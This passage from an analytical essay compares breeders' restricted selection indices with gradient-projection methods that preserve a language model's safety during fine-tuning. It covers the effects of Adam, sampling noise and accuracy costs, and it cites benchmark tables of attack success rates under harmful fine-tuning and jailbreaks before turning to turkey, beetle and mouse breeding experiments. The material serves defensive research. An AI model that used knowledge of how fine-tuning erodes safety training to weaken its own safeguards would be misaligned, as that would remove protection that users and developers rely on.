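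Ridenhour examines steps that are not small. Near a simple fitness peak, each generation multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1 - pa$, where $p$ is the genetic variance and $a$ is the curvature of log fitness. If $pa$ is 0.5, the distance halves. If it is 1.7, the population overshoots but still gets closer, and if it is 2.2, each generation lands further away than the last. The distance shrinks only when $pa$ is below 2, and the learning rate in gradient descent has the same limit. For several traits, Ridenhour proves that changes in $G$ cannot destabilise a peak if the genetic variance in every direction stays below a similar limit.

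These results support the first half of the comparison, that selection and training both multiply a gradient by a matrix. The second half concerns the restrictions and needs only algebra, because each restriction sets a linear combination of the resulting changes to zero.

### How Adam breaks the restriction

The choice of metric matters in practice because the optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by roughly the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, which makes the steps smaller for weights with large recent gradients. If the second weight's gradients have recently been four times as large as the first's, Adam multiplies the two entries by factors in the ratio 1 to 0.25.

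Suppose the developer projects first and Adam rescales afterwards. The projected gradient (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.125), whose inner product with the safety gradient (−1, 1) is −0.375. With a step size of 0.1, the safety loss rises by 0.0375. Without projection, it would have risen by 0.1, so the rescaling has undone more than a third of the protection.

The breeder's formula already allows for this, because $G$ weights each gene by its variance. If the two genes have variances of 1 and 0.25, $G_{UR}$ is still −1 but $G_{RR}$ falls to 1.25. The index becomes U + 0.8R, and the genes' effects on it are 0.2 and 0.8. Selection moves each gene by its effect times its variance, which gives (0.2, 0.2) and leaves R unchanged.

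A developer can copy this by including Adam's factors in both inner products. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the gradient to pass to the rescaling step is

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{safe}}^{\top}D\,g_{\text{task}}}{g_{\text{safe}}^{\top}D\,g_{\text{safe}}}\;g_{\text{safe}}$$

Rescaling this gradient gives a step with no first-order effect on the safety loss.

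Applying the ordinary projection after Adam has rescaled the task gradient also holds the safety loss fixed, but it can raise the task loss. To first order, the weighted formula never does. For example, with a task gradient of (1, −2), the rescaled gradient is (1, −0.5) and its ordinary projection is (0.25, 0.25), which raises the task loss by 0.025. The weighted formula gives (−0.2, −0.2), which lowers the task loss by 0.02.

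Adam has a second feature that causes trouble, called momentum: each step includes a running average of past gradients. The developer projected those gradients against earlier safety gradients, so they may conflict with the current one. Momentum has no counterpart in Lande's equation. Grimmer points out that a population under no selection moves only by random genetic drift, whereas Adam keeps going in its previous direction. Grimmer's repair lets past gradients amplify the current one only where the two align. For a developer protecting safety, a more direct remedy is to correct the finished step $d$, momentum included:

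$$d_{\text{proj}} = d - \frac{g_{\text{safe}}\cdot d}{g_{\text{safe}}^{\top}D\,g_{\text{safe}}}\;D\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

This gives the same step as the weighted formula when there is no momentum. With momentum, the step still keeps the safety loss fixed, but the old gradients may now point the wrong way for the task.

### Relatives and sampled prompts

Both calculations are subject to sampling error. The breeder calculates the restriction from an estimate of $G$, so errors in that estimate carry over. A developer can calculate the safety gradient exactly for any given set of prompts, but those prompts are only a sample of all the harmful requests the developer wants the model to keep refusing.

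Suppose that the gradient from a small batch is the true average gradient $g$ plus a part $e$ peculiar to those prompts. With billions of weights, $e$ may be nearly perpendicular to both $g$ and the task gradient. Projecting along $g + e$ then leaves a fraction of the original conflict in place:

$$\frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

If the true gradient and the noise in its estimate are equally long, the projection removes only half of the conflict. The noise lengthens the estimated gradient, so the developer divides by too large a number and subtracts too little.

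A breeder makes the same mistake by choosing parents whose measured R is exactly average. In the earlier example, the breeder in effect divided by the phenotypic variance, and so subtracted 0.3R instead of 0.6R. This too removed only half of the genetic covariance.

Breeders avoid the mistake by using relatives, which share genes but ideally not circumstances. A developer could similarly use two separate batches of safety prompts. The batches share $g$ but not $e$, so the inner product of their gradients estimates $\lVert g\rVert^2$ without the noise. Using this estimate as the denominator would remove the whole conflict on average, but would also put more of $e$ into the update. How much this matters depends on the size of $e$. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' finding that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction suggests that $e$ may be small for similar prompts.

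No correction of this kind can make up for types of harmful request that are missing from the sample.

### Populations run out of variation

A breeder can only choose among the animals that exist. Frank explains that strong selection makes the better variants common, which reduces the variance that further selection depends on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. In one of Ridenhour's examples, two traits start at 3 and have their optimum at 1. The second trait reaches the optimum, but the genetic variance of the first shrinks so quickly that the trait never falls below 2.

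Genetic variation is also uneven before selection begins. Vanchurin notes that studies of genetic covariance often find around 100 effective independent directions, in a genome of about a billion positions. Fine-tuning changes a single model, so it doesn't rely on variation in a population, which selection can use up. It can move the weights in any direction in which the loss has a slope, although LoRA limits the available directions.

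The loss of variation affects the restriction as well as the speed of improvement. In the earlier example, both genes had variances of 1. If the second gene's variance falls to 0.25, the genetic correlation between U and R goes from −0.71 to −0.89, even though neither gene's effects have changed. If the breeder keeps using the old index, U + 0.5R, the change in R is proportional to −1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = −0.375. This is the same number as in the Adam example because in both cases the correction assumes equal scaling, while the actual scaling is 1 and 0.25.

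In training, the gradients change as the weights move, because the loss is curved. If the safety loss has a curvature of 1 along the projected direction (0.5, 0.5), a step of size 0.1 raises it by 0.0025 despite the projection, and ten such steps raise it by 0.025. Covering the same distance in a hundred steps of size 0.01, with a new safety gradient at each step, raises it by only 0.0025 but takes more computing time. A breeder who wants to update $G$ just as often needs new records from every generation, and has to wait for each generation to grow up.

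### Corresponding quantities and assumptions

| | Restricted selection index | Gradient projection |
|---|---|---|
| What the restriction holds still | Expected mean of a trait in the next generation | Average safety loss on the chosen prompts |
| What the user chooses | Index coefficients | Weights on the behaviours' gradients |
| Source of side effects | Genetic covariances, $G$ | Inner products between gradients, $K$ |
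| Strength of the link between two traits or behaviours | Genetic correlation | Cosine of the angle between gradients |
| Size of the step | Selection intensity and genetic variance | Learning rate and length of the gradient |
| Scaling of each gene or weight | Variance of the gene in the population | Equal in plain gradient descent; set by recent gradients in Adam |
| Noise in the information used | Environmental effects on measurements, included in $P$ | Peculiarities of the sampled prompts, which the usual projection ignores |
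| How the user obtains the numbers | Estimates from relatives | Exact calculation on a sample of prompts |
| Main assumption about shape | Additive gene effects and normally distributed traits | A nearly straight loss over each step |
| What makes the numbers out of date | Changes in how common gene variants are | Movement of the weights |
| How often the user can update them | When records from a new generation arrive | At every training step |

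## How much improvement does the restriction cost?

A restriction reduces improvement only slightly when the protected trait or behaviour is weakly related to the one the user wants to improve, but greatly when the two are closely related. Breeders can calculate the reduction from the genetic correlation between the two traits, using a short formula. The same formula applies to a single gradient step, where it usually predicts a very small reduction. Some published fine-tuning tests show much larger reductions, which seem to come mostly from how the researchers set up the training.

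### The loss with exact breeding values

Suppose that a breeder knows every animal's breeding values exactly and wants to improve only U. Without a restriction, the breeder ranks the animals on $A_U$ and gains $i\,\sigma_U$ per generation, where $\sigma_U$ now means the standard deviation of the breeding values. If R has to stay still, the index is

$$I = A_U - \frac{G_{UR}}{G_{RR}}\,A_R$$

and its variance is

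$$\sigma_I^2 = G_{UU} - \frac{G_{UR}^2}{G_{RR}} = \sigma_U^2\,(1-r^2)$$

where $r$ is the genetic correlation between U and R. The gain in U is $i$ times the covariance of the index with $A_U$, divided by $\sigma_I$. That covariance also equals $\sigma_I^2$, because $A_U$ is the index plus a multiple of $A_R$, and the restriction makes the index uncorrelated with $A_R$. The gain is therefore

$$i\,\sigma_I = i\,\sigma_U\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

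The restriction keeps a share $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the gain, whether the correlation is positive or negative.

| Genetic correlation | Share of the gain kept | Generations needed, relative to no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.29 |

The last column assumes that the variances and covariances stay the same from one generation to the next.

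### What noisy measurements add

Breeders have only measurements, not exact breeding values. In the earlier example with a genetic correlation of 0.6, exact breeding values would let the restricted index keep 80% of the gain in U. With measurements at heritabilities of one half, it kept only 61%, a gain of 0.45 per unit of selection intensity compared with 0.74 without the restriction. Subtracting 0.6R removes 36% of the genetic variance in U and adds the measurement noise of R. The total variance stays at 2, so the heritability of the score falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

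The formula still works if $r$ is the correlation between two indices, the ordinary one and the best index for raising R. In the example this correlation is 0.79, so the formula gives $\sqrt{1-0.79^2} = 0.61$. The two indices use the same noisy measurements, so they are more strongly correlated than the true breeding values are.

For the turkeys, with their genetic correlation of 0.7, the breeder would keep 71% of the gain in growth if the breeding values were known exactly. With heritabilities of 0.4 and unrelated environmental effects on the two weights, the breeder would keep 45%, and the young birds' weight would rise by about 0.10 kg per generation instead of 0.22 kg.

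Noise always increases the share of improvement lost to the restriction when the environment affects the two traits independently, but it can reduce that loss when the environment affects both traits together. If the phenotypic covariance in the first example were 1.5 instead of 0.6, the restricted index would keep 92% of the gain. Measured R would then partly reflect how favourable an animal's environment had been, so subtracting it would correct U for that effect.

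### The loss for a gradient step

For gradients, the angle $\theta$ between the task gradient and the safety gradient determines the loss. The projected gradient has length $\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert \sin\theta$. A step of fixed length $s$ against it lowers the task loss by

$$s\,\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert \sin\theta$$

compared with $s\,\lVert g_{\text{task}}\rVert$ without the projection. Since $\sin\theta = \sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$, this is the breeder's formula with the cosine in place of the genetic correlation.

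A fixed step length matches breeding, because a breeder who keeps the top 5% of animals selects equally hard on either index. With a fixed learning rate, the projection also shortens the step, so the gain falls to $\sin^2\theta$ of its unrestricted value. In the two-weight example, where the angle was 135°, this halved the progress, while a step of the original length would have kept 71% of it. Adam's steps depend little on the overall length of the gradient, so $\sin\theta$ is probably the better estimate for most fine-tuning.

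The measured angles imply very small losses. At the strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues found, a cosine of −0.16 on entirely harmful data, the restriction would reduce the task gain by 1.3%. At a cosine of −0.05, the loss would be about 0.1%. Gao and colleagues found conflicts in a large fraction of training steps, but even at a cosine of −0.3 the loss would be less than 5%.

### Why one restriction can be cheap and many can be expensive

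Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions their squared cosine averages $1/n$, so removing one random direction from the gradient of a LoRA adapter with 131,000 weights would reduce the gain by about four parts per million.

With several perpendicular protected directions, the share that remains is

$$\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta_1-\cos^2\theta_2-\dots-\cos^2\theta_k}$$

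If the $k$ protected directions are random, the fraction of the task gain that remains is about $\sqrt{1-k/n}$, where $n is the total number of dimensions. A method would have to protect 19% of the dimensions to reduce the gain by 10%. But gradients are not random, because a model uses many of the same weights to process harmful and harmless requests. A null-space method that protects the most heavily used directions may therefore remove much more of the task gradient than the share of dimensions it protects would suggest.

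A restriction that barely reduces improvement on the task can also be protecting the wrong direction. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight difference between a safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart with the updates produced by harmful fine-tuning, and found an average cosine of only 0.0006. Removing the direction of this difference from every update would barely affect task performance, but restricting movement along it did not stop the model from becoming unsafe. The AsFT method instead penalises movement perpendicular to the difference.

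Extra restrictions reduce improvement sooner in breeding, because breeders work with a few traits that often share genes. Suppose each restricted trait has a genetic correlation of 0.5 with U and none with the other restricted traits. With exact breeding values, one restriction keeps 87% of the gain, two keep 71%, three keep 50% and four keep none.

Holding another trait constant can further reduce the gain in U, even if that trait is genetically unrelated to U. Suppose that R has a correlation of 0.5 with both U and a third trait, S, while U and S are uncorrelated. To keep R constant, the breeder has to select against it, which also lowers S. If the breeder has to keep S constant too, they keep 82% of the gain instead of 87%.

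### Calculations for wheat and potatoes

Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, used formulas rather than simulations of random populations to calculate the expected gains from restricted and unrestricted indices in a hybrid wheat programme. Their standard case has two hypothetical traits with equal variances and equal economic weights. For each index, they searched for the best way to divide a budget equivalent to 10,000 field plots among breeding lines, test locations and the plants used as test partners.

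They measured the annual gain in net merit, which is the sum of the gains in the two traits weighted by their economic value. In a programme that selects on DNA data and then on one stage of field trials, the unrestricted indices produced 13.5% more gain than the restricted one when the genetic correlation was −0.5, and 112.2% more when it was +0.5.

The formula for a single improved trait would give the same loss in both cases, since the sign of $r$ doesn't matter. The difference arises because the second trait is also worth money here, so holding it still means giving up a gain that the breeder wanted. With exact breeding values, the unrestricted gain in merit is $i\sqrt{2+2r}$ and the restricted gain is $i\sqrt{1-r^2}$, in units of the traits' common genetic standard deviation. Their ratio is

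$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-r}}$$

This predicts advantages of 15% and 100%, close to the calculated figures. When the correlation is positive, the breeder could have improved both traits together, so the restriction reduces improvement the most.

Marulanda and colleagues also used variances estimated from real hybrid wheat. Grain yield had a genetic correlation of −0.40 with protein content, and holding protein content fixed lowered the expected gain in yield by about 10% compared with selecting on yield alone. The formula predicts 8%. Yield had a correlation of −0.18 with sedimentation volume, a measure of baking quality, and holding that fixed lowered the expected gain by about 2%, as the formula predicts.

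Endelman (2023), in *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials*, used records of 943 potato clones tested over six years. The aim was to improve yield and the colour of fried potato chips equally without making the plants mature later. The genetic correlation between yield and late maturity was 0.57. Responses are in genetic standard deviations per unit of selection intensity.

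| Trait | Unrestricted index | Restricted index |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Fry colour | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Later maturity | 0.47 | 0 |

The restriction reduces the sum of the two wanted gains from 1.05 to 0.81, or 77% of the unrestricted total. For breeding values known exactly, the formula gives 82%, using the correlation of 0.57 between maturity and the two wanted traits combined. Nearly all of the loss is in yield, the wanted trait more closely correlated with maturity.

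These are all predictions, and breeders can see different gains in live animals. The formulas and the calculations share most of their assumptions, so their agreement shows that the short formula approximates the full theory well, but not that the theory is right.

### How much accuracy protective methods cost

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with several other methods for preserving safety, including SafeDelta, which edits the weights after training. The table gives each method's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and its attack success rate averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Both are percentages. AsFT and Lisa train LoRA adapters, while SafeInstr, SafeDelta and WSR-Tune build on full fine-tuning.

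| Method | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-7B attack success | Gemma-2-9B accuracy | Gemma-2-9B attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 20.8 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| SafeInstr | 38.4 | 13.6 | 70.9 | 8.5 | 67.7 | 6.7 |
| SafeDelta | 19.8 | 5.6 | 64.4 | 4.5 | 66.9 | 3.8 |
| WSR-Tune | 39.0 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 5.0 | 70.8 | 2.7 |
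| LoRA | 36.2 | 25.9 | 70.7 | 12.9 | 71.2 | 3.1 |
| AsFT | 19.7 | 5.3 | 36.6 | 4.8 | 71.6 | 3.7 |
| Lisa | 14.4 | 10.0 | 65.3 | 3.0 | 70.9 | 4.2 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, AsFT loses about half the accuracy on Llama and Gemma but gains more than four points on Qwen. Ordinary LoRA is a fairer comparison, since AsFT also trains adapters. Compared with LoRA, AsFT gains only 0.4 points on Qwen and loses 16.5 on Llama and 34.1 on Gemma.

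Final accuracy understates how much improvement a method loses, because it includes problems the model could already solve before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues' tables omit the starting accuracy, but Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 13.8% in the GuardSpace tests, which may have used different prompts. If that figure applies here, AsFT kept about a quarter of ordinary LoRA's gain, and Lisa kept almost none. WSR-Tune kept 92% of full fine-tuning's gain.

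AsFT and SafeDelta may have kept even less of the improvement. Their accuracies on Llama-2-7B differ by less than 0.1 points, and on Llama-2-13B both scored 28.43%, compared with 45.9% for full fine-tuning. Since the two methods work differently, their scores most likely match because both left the models close to where they started.

It is doubtful that fine-tuning improved the newer models at all. Niu and colleagues measured 81.7% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B before any training, well above every Qwen result in the table. If full fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics, a method could score higher just by changing the model less. There is a similar problem with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a harder benchmark, where it scored only 12.1% with full fine-tuning but 25.3% with LoRA.

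### Does the theory predict these losses?

The small loss predicted for gradient projection fits the results of Yi and colleagues' tests, where SafeGrad's average accuracy was 0.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning's. Part of that difference may come from SafeGrad's added safety step, which the sine formula leaves out.

AsFT instead penalises movement perpendicular to one permitted direction. If the penalty were strong enough to stop all such movement, the fraction of the improvement that remains would be the cosine, not the sine, of the angle between the task's unrestricted update and that direction. In a space with many dimensions, this cosine is usually close to zero. AsFT can work only because its penalty is weak enough to allow some perpendicular movement, so the improvement lost depends on the strength of the penalty and on how far the task needs to move the weights.

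Three teams have tested some of the same methods with different settings. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training without protection. The baseline is each team's ordinary LoRA run, except for SafeInstr in the last column, where it is full fine-tuning.

| Method | Yi and colleagues, film reviews, Gemma-3-4B | Yang and colleagues, GSM8K, Llama-2-7B | Kim and colleagues, GSM8K, Llama-2-7B |
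|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | −0.1 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Lisa | −0.2 | −4.4 | −21.8 |
| AsFT | not tested | +2.2 | −16.5 |

Yang and colleagues found that AsFT improved performance, while Kim and colleagues found a large loss with the same model, benchmark and penalty strength. Kim and colleagues trained with a learning rate six times as high and adapters of twice the rank. Their unprotected LoRA model also learned much more, reaching 36.2% compared with 23.8% in Yang and colleagues' tests. AsFT's penalty grows with the square of the perpendicular movement, so it should hold the model back more when the task requires a larger update. Kim and colleagues' result on news classification, an easier task, supports this explanation, since AsFT lowered the score there by only 1.3 points.

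The results for Gemma also suggest that safety did not require AsFT's loss of accuracy. Safe LoRA, which corrects the adapter after training, reached nearly the same attack success rate as AsFT (4.9% against 4.8%) with much higher accuracy (69.3% against 36.6%). If safety required the loss, Safe LoRA should have had a similar one. Settings poorly suited to Gemma seem the better explanation, though nobody has tested this by tuning AsFT separately for each model.

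WSR-Tune's accuracy doesn't follow the formula either. If the task gradient were spread evenly over the entries, freezing half of them would leave 71% of the initial speed of learning. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 38.8% with 1% of the entries frozen, 40.4% with 30% and 37.8% with 50%. Most of these differences could be due to chance. With 1,319 test problems, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Kim and colleagues used a single random seed.

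The formula predicts how fast the task loss falls at each step, but final accuracy depends on whether the permitted updates can reach a good solution. A model that learns at 87% of the normal speed can often catch up with 15% more steps. The extra steps may take a developer minutes, whereas a breeder has to wait for more generations. Sun and colleagues likewise describe their projection as a first-order result with no global guarantee. On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, OGPSA kept 71% of DPO's safety gain for Llama but 148% for Qwen, although a formula based on sines cannot predict more than 100%.

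Independent tests would help separate the loss caused by a restriction from the effect of its settings, but each of these three teams was promoting a method of its own. Yi and colleagues' team also included the lead author of Lisa, which lost little accuracy in their tests but protected safety less well than any of the other defences. The GuardSpace figures for AsFT and ordinary LoRA with 10% harmful data are identical to Yang and colleagues', so they probably come from the same runs and are not a further check on AsFT.

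None of the models in these comparisons has more than 13 billion weights, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models have more dimensions in which to learn a task, so a restriction might limit their improvement less. They also often need smaller changes to learn it, which would reduce the improvement lost to a penalty like AsFT's.

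## What happened in breeding when the covariances were wrong or changed?

The gains and losses calculated so far assume that the breeder knows the genetic covariances. In experiments with turkeys, flour beetles and mice, restricted indices kept the restricted trait constant in some lines but not in others. The trait the breeders wanted to change usually responded less than they had predicted. Wrong covariances explain only some of this, because selection also changes the population's genes and small populations change by chance.

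### What a wrong covariance does

In the earlier example, the breeder estimates a genetic covariance of 0.6 between U and R and selects on U − 0.6R. Suppose that the true covariance is 0.8. The standard deviation of the index is 1.41, so in each generation R changes by

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6 \times 1}{1.41} = 0.14$$

per unit of selection intensity. U gains 0.37 instead of the expected 0.45. If the true covariance were 0.4, R would fall by 0.14 and U would gain 0.54.

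This drift is small, but it goes the same way in every generation. If a breeder keeps the best 20% of animals (a selection intensity of 1.4), R would rise by two genetic standard deviations in ten generations. The faulty restriction is still much better than none, because selecting on U alone would raise R four times as fast.

The same calculation works for any two traits. Let $\hat r$ be the genetic correlation that the breeder used and $r$ the true one, and suppose that the variances are right. Then

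$$\Delta R = \frac{i\,\sigma_U\sigma_R\,(r-\hat r)}{\sigma_I} \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{actual gain in U}}{\text{predicted gain in U}} = \frac{1-\hat r\, r}{1-\hat r^2}$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_R$ are genetic standard deviations. For positively correlated traits, a true correlation higher than the estimate makes R follow U and makes U gain less than predicted. A lower one makes R move the opposite way and U gain more. Selecting in the other direction reverses both changes.

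An error in the overall size of $G$ makes the predicted gain wrong but does not break the restriction, because keeping R fixed requires only the right ratio $G_{UR}/G_{RR}$. If the breeder overestimates every genetic variance and covariance by a third, R stays fixed, but U gains only three quarters of the predicted amount.

An error of 0.2 in a correlation is quite possible. *Multitrait restricted and desired gains selection indices* (Eisen, 1993) reports a standard error of 0.21 for a genetic correlation between two index scores in mice, estimated before selection began. Errors in heritability also reduce the efficiency of an index, and *Experimental investigation of errors of heritability estimates in index selection* found in an experiment with flour beetles that overestimates reduced it more than underestimates did.

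### Turkeys and flour beetles

The turkey breeder's problem comes from an experiment that Abplanalp, Ogasawara and Asmundson reported in 1963, in which turkeys were selected for seven generations to be heavier at 8 weeks but no heavier at 24 weeks. McCarthy and Doolittle (1977) report in *Effects of selection for independent changes* that the restriction succeeded, and that weight at 8 weeks rose steadily but considerably less than expected from estimates in the original flock.

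Abplanalp and colleagues had assumed a genetic correlation of 0.8, but their later estimates from the selected lines' responses (the realised genetic correlation) were 0.5 and 1.0. McCarthy recalculated them and found consistent values of 0.6.

If the true correlation was 0.6, the error in the correlation cannot explain the shortfall. If the variances were correct, the formula gives a gain in the young birds 44% larger than predicted and a fall in adult weight. The results fit better with an overestimate of all the genetic variances and covariances, or with weaker selection than planned. Either would make the gain smaller than predicted without disturbing the restriction.

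Okada and Hardin (1967, 1970) selected flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) for larval weight over 13 generations while trying to hold adult weight constant. McCarthy and Doolittle judge that the method generally worked, although larval weight changed much less than expected and the lines selected for heavier and lighter larvae responded unequally.

Okada and Hardin estimated the genetic correlation as 0.2 in the original population and 0.4 from the selected lines. If they built the index on the lower figure and the higher one was right, the formula predicts a shortfall of only 4%. An error in the correlation was therefore not the main reason for the poor response here either.

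In 1967, Scheinberg, Bell and Anderson tried to change one of three traits in beetles (larval weight, development time and pupal weight) over ten generations while holding the other two constant. The selected traits responded much less than predicted, and in most cases the restricted traits changed as well. An index with two restrictions depends on five entries of $G$ instead of two, so more estimates can be wrong. But McCarthy and Doolittle's summary doesn't give the size of the changes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure this explains.

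A later beetle study, *Experimental comparison of restricted selection index and restricted independent culling levels* (Campo and Villanueva, 1987), was more successful. It tested the index in two one-generation experiments with replicates. In the experiment that restricted pupal weight, the index increased adult weight. In the other, it increased egg laying without significantly changing adult weight.

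These results show that the calculation can work with recent estimates, but they can't show whether the restriction would last, because a drift of 0.14 genetic standard deviations in one generation would be hard to detect.

### Mice selected for weight at two ages

McCarthy and Doolittle tried to change the weight of mice at 5 weeks without changing it at 10 weeks, and the reverse. This is a demanding test because the two weights are closely related. The experiment is also unusually informative because they selected in both directions for 14 generations and published their predictions alongside the results.

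They first selected separate lines for each weight alone. After seven generations, they used the responses of these lines to estimate the heritabilities and the genetic correlation, and built the restricted indices from those estimates. The index for 5-week weight was 1.6 times the 5-week weight minus the 10-week weight. The index for 10-week weight was calculated as 1.1 times the 10-week weight minus the 5-week weight, but they rounded 1.1 to 1, so they selected on growth between the two ages.

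The table shows the changes in grams over all 14 generations, compared with unselected control mice. The controls weighed an average of 20.3 g at 5 weeks and 27.2 g at 10 weeks.

| Aim of the line | Selected weight, predicted | Selected weight, observed | Restricted weight, predicted | Restricted weight, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier at 5 weeks, same at 10 | +7.95 | +1.86 | −0.51 | +0.59 |
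| Lighter at 5 weeks, same at 10 | −5.04 | −5.00 | −0.09 | −3.50 |
| Heavier at 10 weeks, same at 5 | +3.56 | +3.69 | −0.43 | −0.98 |
| Lighter at 10 weeks, same at 5 | −2.96 | −5.76 | +0.34 | −3.08 |

In both upward lines the restricted weight stayed within about a gram of the control, and neither change was statistically significant. In both downward lines it fell by more than 3 g. How well a line met its predicted response did not show whether the restriction had held. The line selected to be lighter at 5 weeks responded almost exactly as predicted, yet its restricted 10-week weight fell by 3.50 g. The line selected to be heavier at 5 weeks kept its 10-week weight but achieved less than a quarter of the predicted gain.

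Random genetic drift could account for the small changes but probably not the large ones. Drift happens because a finite number of parents never passes on a perfectly representative sample of genes. Inbreeding in the control lines rose by about 1.1% per generation. At that rate, drift would typically move a line's average weight by about 1 g over 14 generations, but the restricted weights in the downward lines fell by about three times as much.

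Half the difference between each upward line and its downward counterpart measures the effect of selecting in opposite directions, and cancels anything that moved both lines the same way, such as a chance change in the control mice. By this measure, in the lines selected on 5-week weight, the selected weight changed by 3.43 g and the restricted weight by 2.05 g, or 60% as much. In the lines selected on 10-week weight, the selected weight changed by 4.73 g and the restricted weight by 1.05 g, or 22% as much.

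This suggests that the index assumed too low a genetic correlation. The coefficients that McCarthy and Doolittle calculated imply a correlation of about 0.75, but they estimated 0.91 from all 15 generations of single-weight selection. The table compares the two values with what happened, using McCarthy and Doolittle's heritabilities and the standard deviations of the control mice.

| | If the correlation is 0.75 | If the correlation is 0.91 | Observed |
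|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted change as a share of selected change, 5-week lines | 7% | 63% | 60% |
| Restricted change as a share of selected change, 10-week lines | −28% | 18% | 22% |
| Heritability of the index scores | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

The higher correlation fits every row much better. If it is right, selection raised the restricted weight in the upward lines and lowered it in the downward ones, while something else lowered both weights in all four lines by 1 to 2 g. The two effects would have added together in the downward lines and largely cancelled in the upward ones, so the restricted weight would have held steady in the upward lines partly by luck.

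This interpretation relies on only one line for each selection aim, so a chance change in any line could make it wrong. There is evidence of such changes. In the line selected for higher weight at 5 weeks, average 10-week weight should have stayed the same, but it rose by 2.84 g over the first five generations. Most of that increase had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

The higher correlation also does not explain the largest shortfall. Raising the correlation from 0.75 to 0.91 lowers the expected gain in 5-week weight by only a quarter, but the upward line fell short by more than three quarters.

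McCarthy and Doolittle also tested a simpler method, independent culling levels, which uses no covariances. From each small litter, they picked the two mice of each sex that were heaviest at 5 weeks, then bred from whichever of the two was lighter at 10 weeks. In other lines they did the reverse. The chosen parents' weights at 10 weeks were close to average.

Neither weight changed in the two lines selected to be heavier at 5 weeks. In one of the lines selected to be lighter, 5-week weight fell by 4.90 g over 22 generations, but 10-week weight also fell, by 3.59 g. This is the problem described earlier, where parents with average measurements of R still pass on genes that change it. In two of its four lines, the restricted index at least produced a real change in the selected weight with little change in the other.

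### Mice selected for growth, feed intake and fat

In a mouse experiment published in 1977, Eisen tried to change growth after weaning while holding feed intake constant. According to Mortimer and James, Eisen selected one line for more growth and one for less over ten generations. Both lines responded as expected for the first four generations. After that, feed intake tended to rise in the line selected for more growth and fall in the other.

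A restricted trait that follows the selected trait in both directions suggests that the true covariance was larger than the index assumed. The delay suggests that the covariance had changed since the start, which is how Eisen interpreted it. But a small error from the start could also take four generations to show, and with only one line in each direction, the result could be due to chance.

Eisen later tried to change the weight of a fat pad in male mice without changing body weight. The first phase lasted eight generations and had two replicate lines in each direction. The high-fat lines responded as expected, but in the low-fat lines fat did not fall and body weight rose.

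Weak selection could not explain the low-fat index's failure. Eisen had chosen the best mice within each family, which limits how far the parents can exceed the population average. To test whether this was the problem, Eisen crossed the replicate lines, let the mice mate at random for two generations and then selected the best mice regardless of family (*Long-term restricted index selection in mice designed to change fat-content*, 1995). The high-fat index again worked as expected, but with the low-fat index, body weight rose again and fat fell only slightly.

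A single wrong covariance can't explain it either. Fat and body weight tend to rise together, so the low-fat index has to favour heavier mice to stop body weight from falling with fat. A wrong covariance could make the index favour them too strongly, and body weight would rise. The high-fat index applies the same correction in reverse, so the same error should have made body weight fall in the high-fat lines, but it did not.

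Eisen suggested that restricted indices may be especially sensitive to changes in how common gene variants are, but could not rule out random genetic drift or linkage disequilibrium (variants of different genes occurring together more or less often than expected by chance) as explanations. Failure in both phases makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the second phase used descendants of the first phase's population, so the two failures are weaker evidence against chance than failures in two independent experiments would be.

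Eisen's 1993 experiment shows why a breeder should measure the restricted trait itself. Eisen selected one group of mice on an index meant to increase body weight and hind-carcass weight without changing fat. The index scores responded very well to selection, with a realised heritability of 0.65, twice the 0.32 estimated beforehand. Yet the changes in the individual traits did not closely match the predictions. Eisen listed random genetic drift, weak selection, errors in the estimates and changes in the genetic parameters as possible reasons, and suggested that selecting traits in opposition to each other may magnify the effects of these factors.

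Index scores can hide a failed restriction because errors in different traits can cancel. In the two-trait example, the breeder expects U to rise by 0.45 and R to stay the same, so the score U − 0.6R should rise by 0.45. If U rose by 0.57 and R by 0.20, the score would still rise by 0.45, as predicted, even though R had changed.

### How selection itself can break the restriction

Mortimer and James used a computer model to test whether selection alone could make a restricted index fail. The model has no sampling error and no random genetic drift. The index is exactly right at the start, and the breeder keeps using the same coefficients for ten generations.

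Four genes affect two traits, X and Y. Gene A affects only X and gene D affects only Y. Gene B changes both traits in the same direction, and gene C changes them in opposite directions. Each gene has two variants, and the effects of different genes add together. Mortimer and James tried seven sets of gene effects and seven sets of starting frequencies. They selected in either direction, keeping the best 40%, 20% or 5% of animals.

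A gene contributes $2p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance of a trait, where $p$ is the frequency of one variant and $a$ is the effect of each copy. The contribution is largest when both variants are equally common and disappears when one is lost. Selection therefore alters the variances and covariances by changing $p$.

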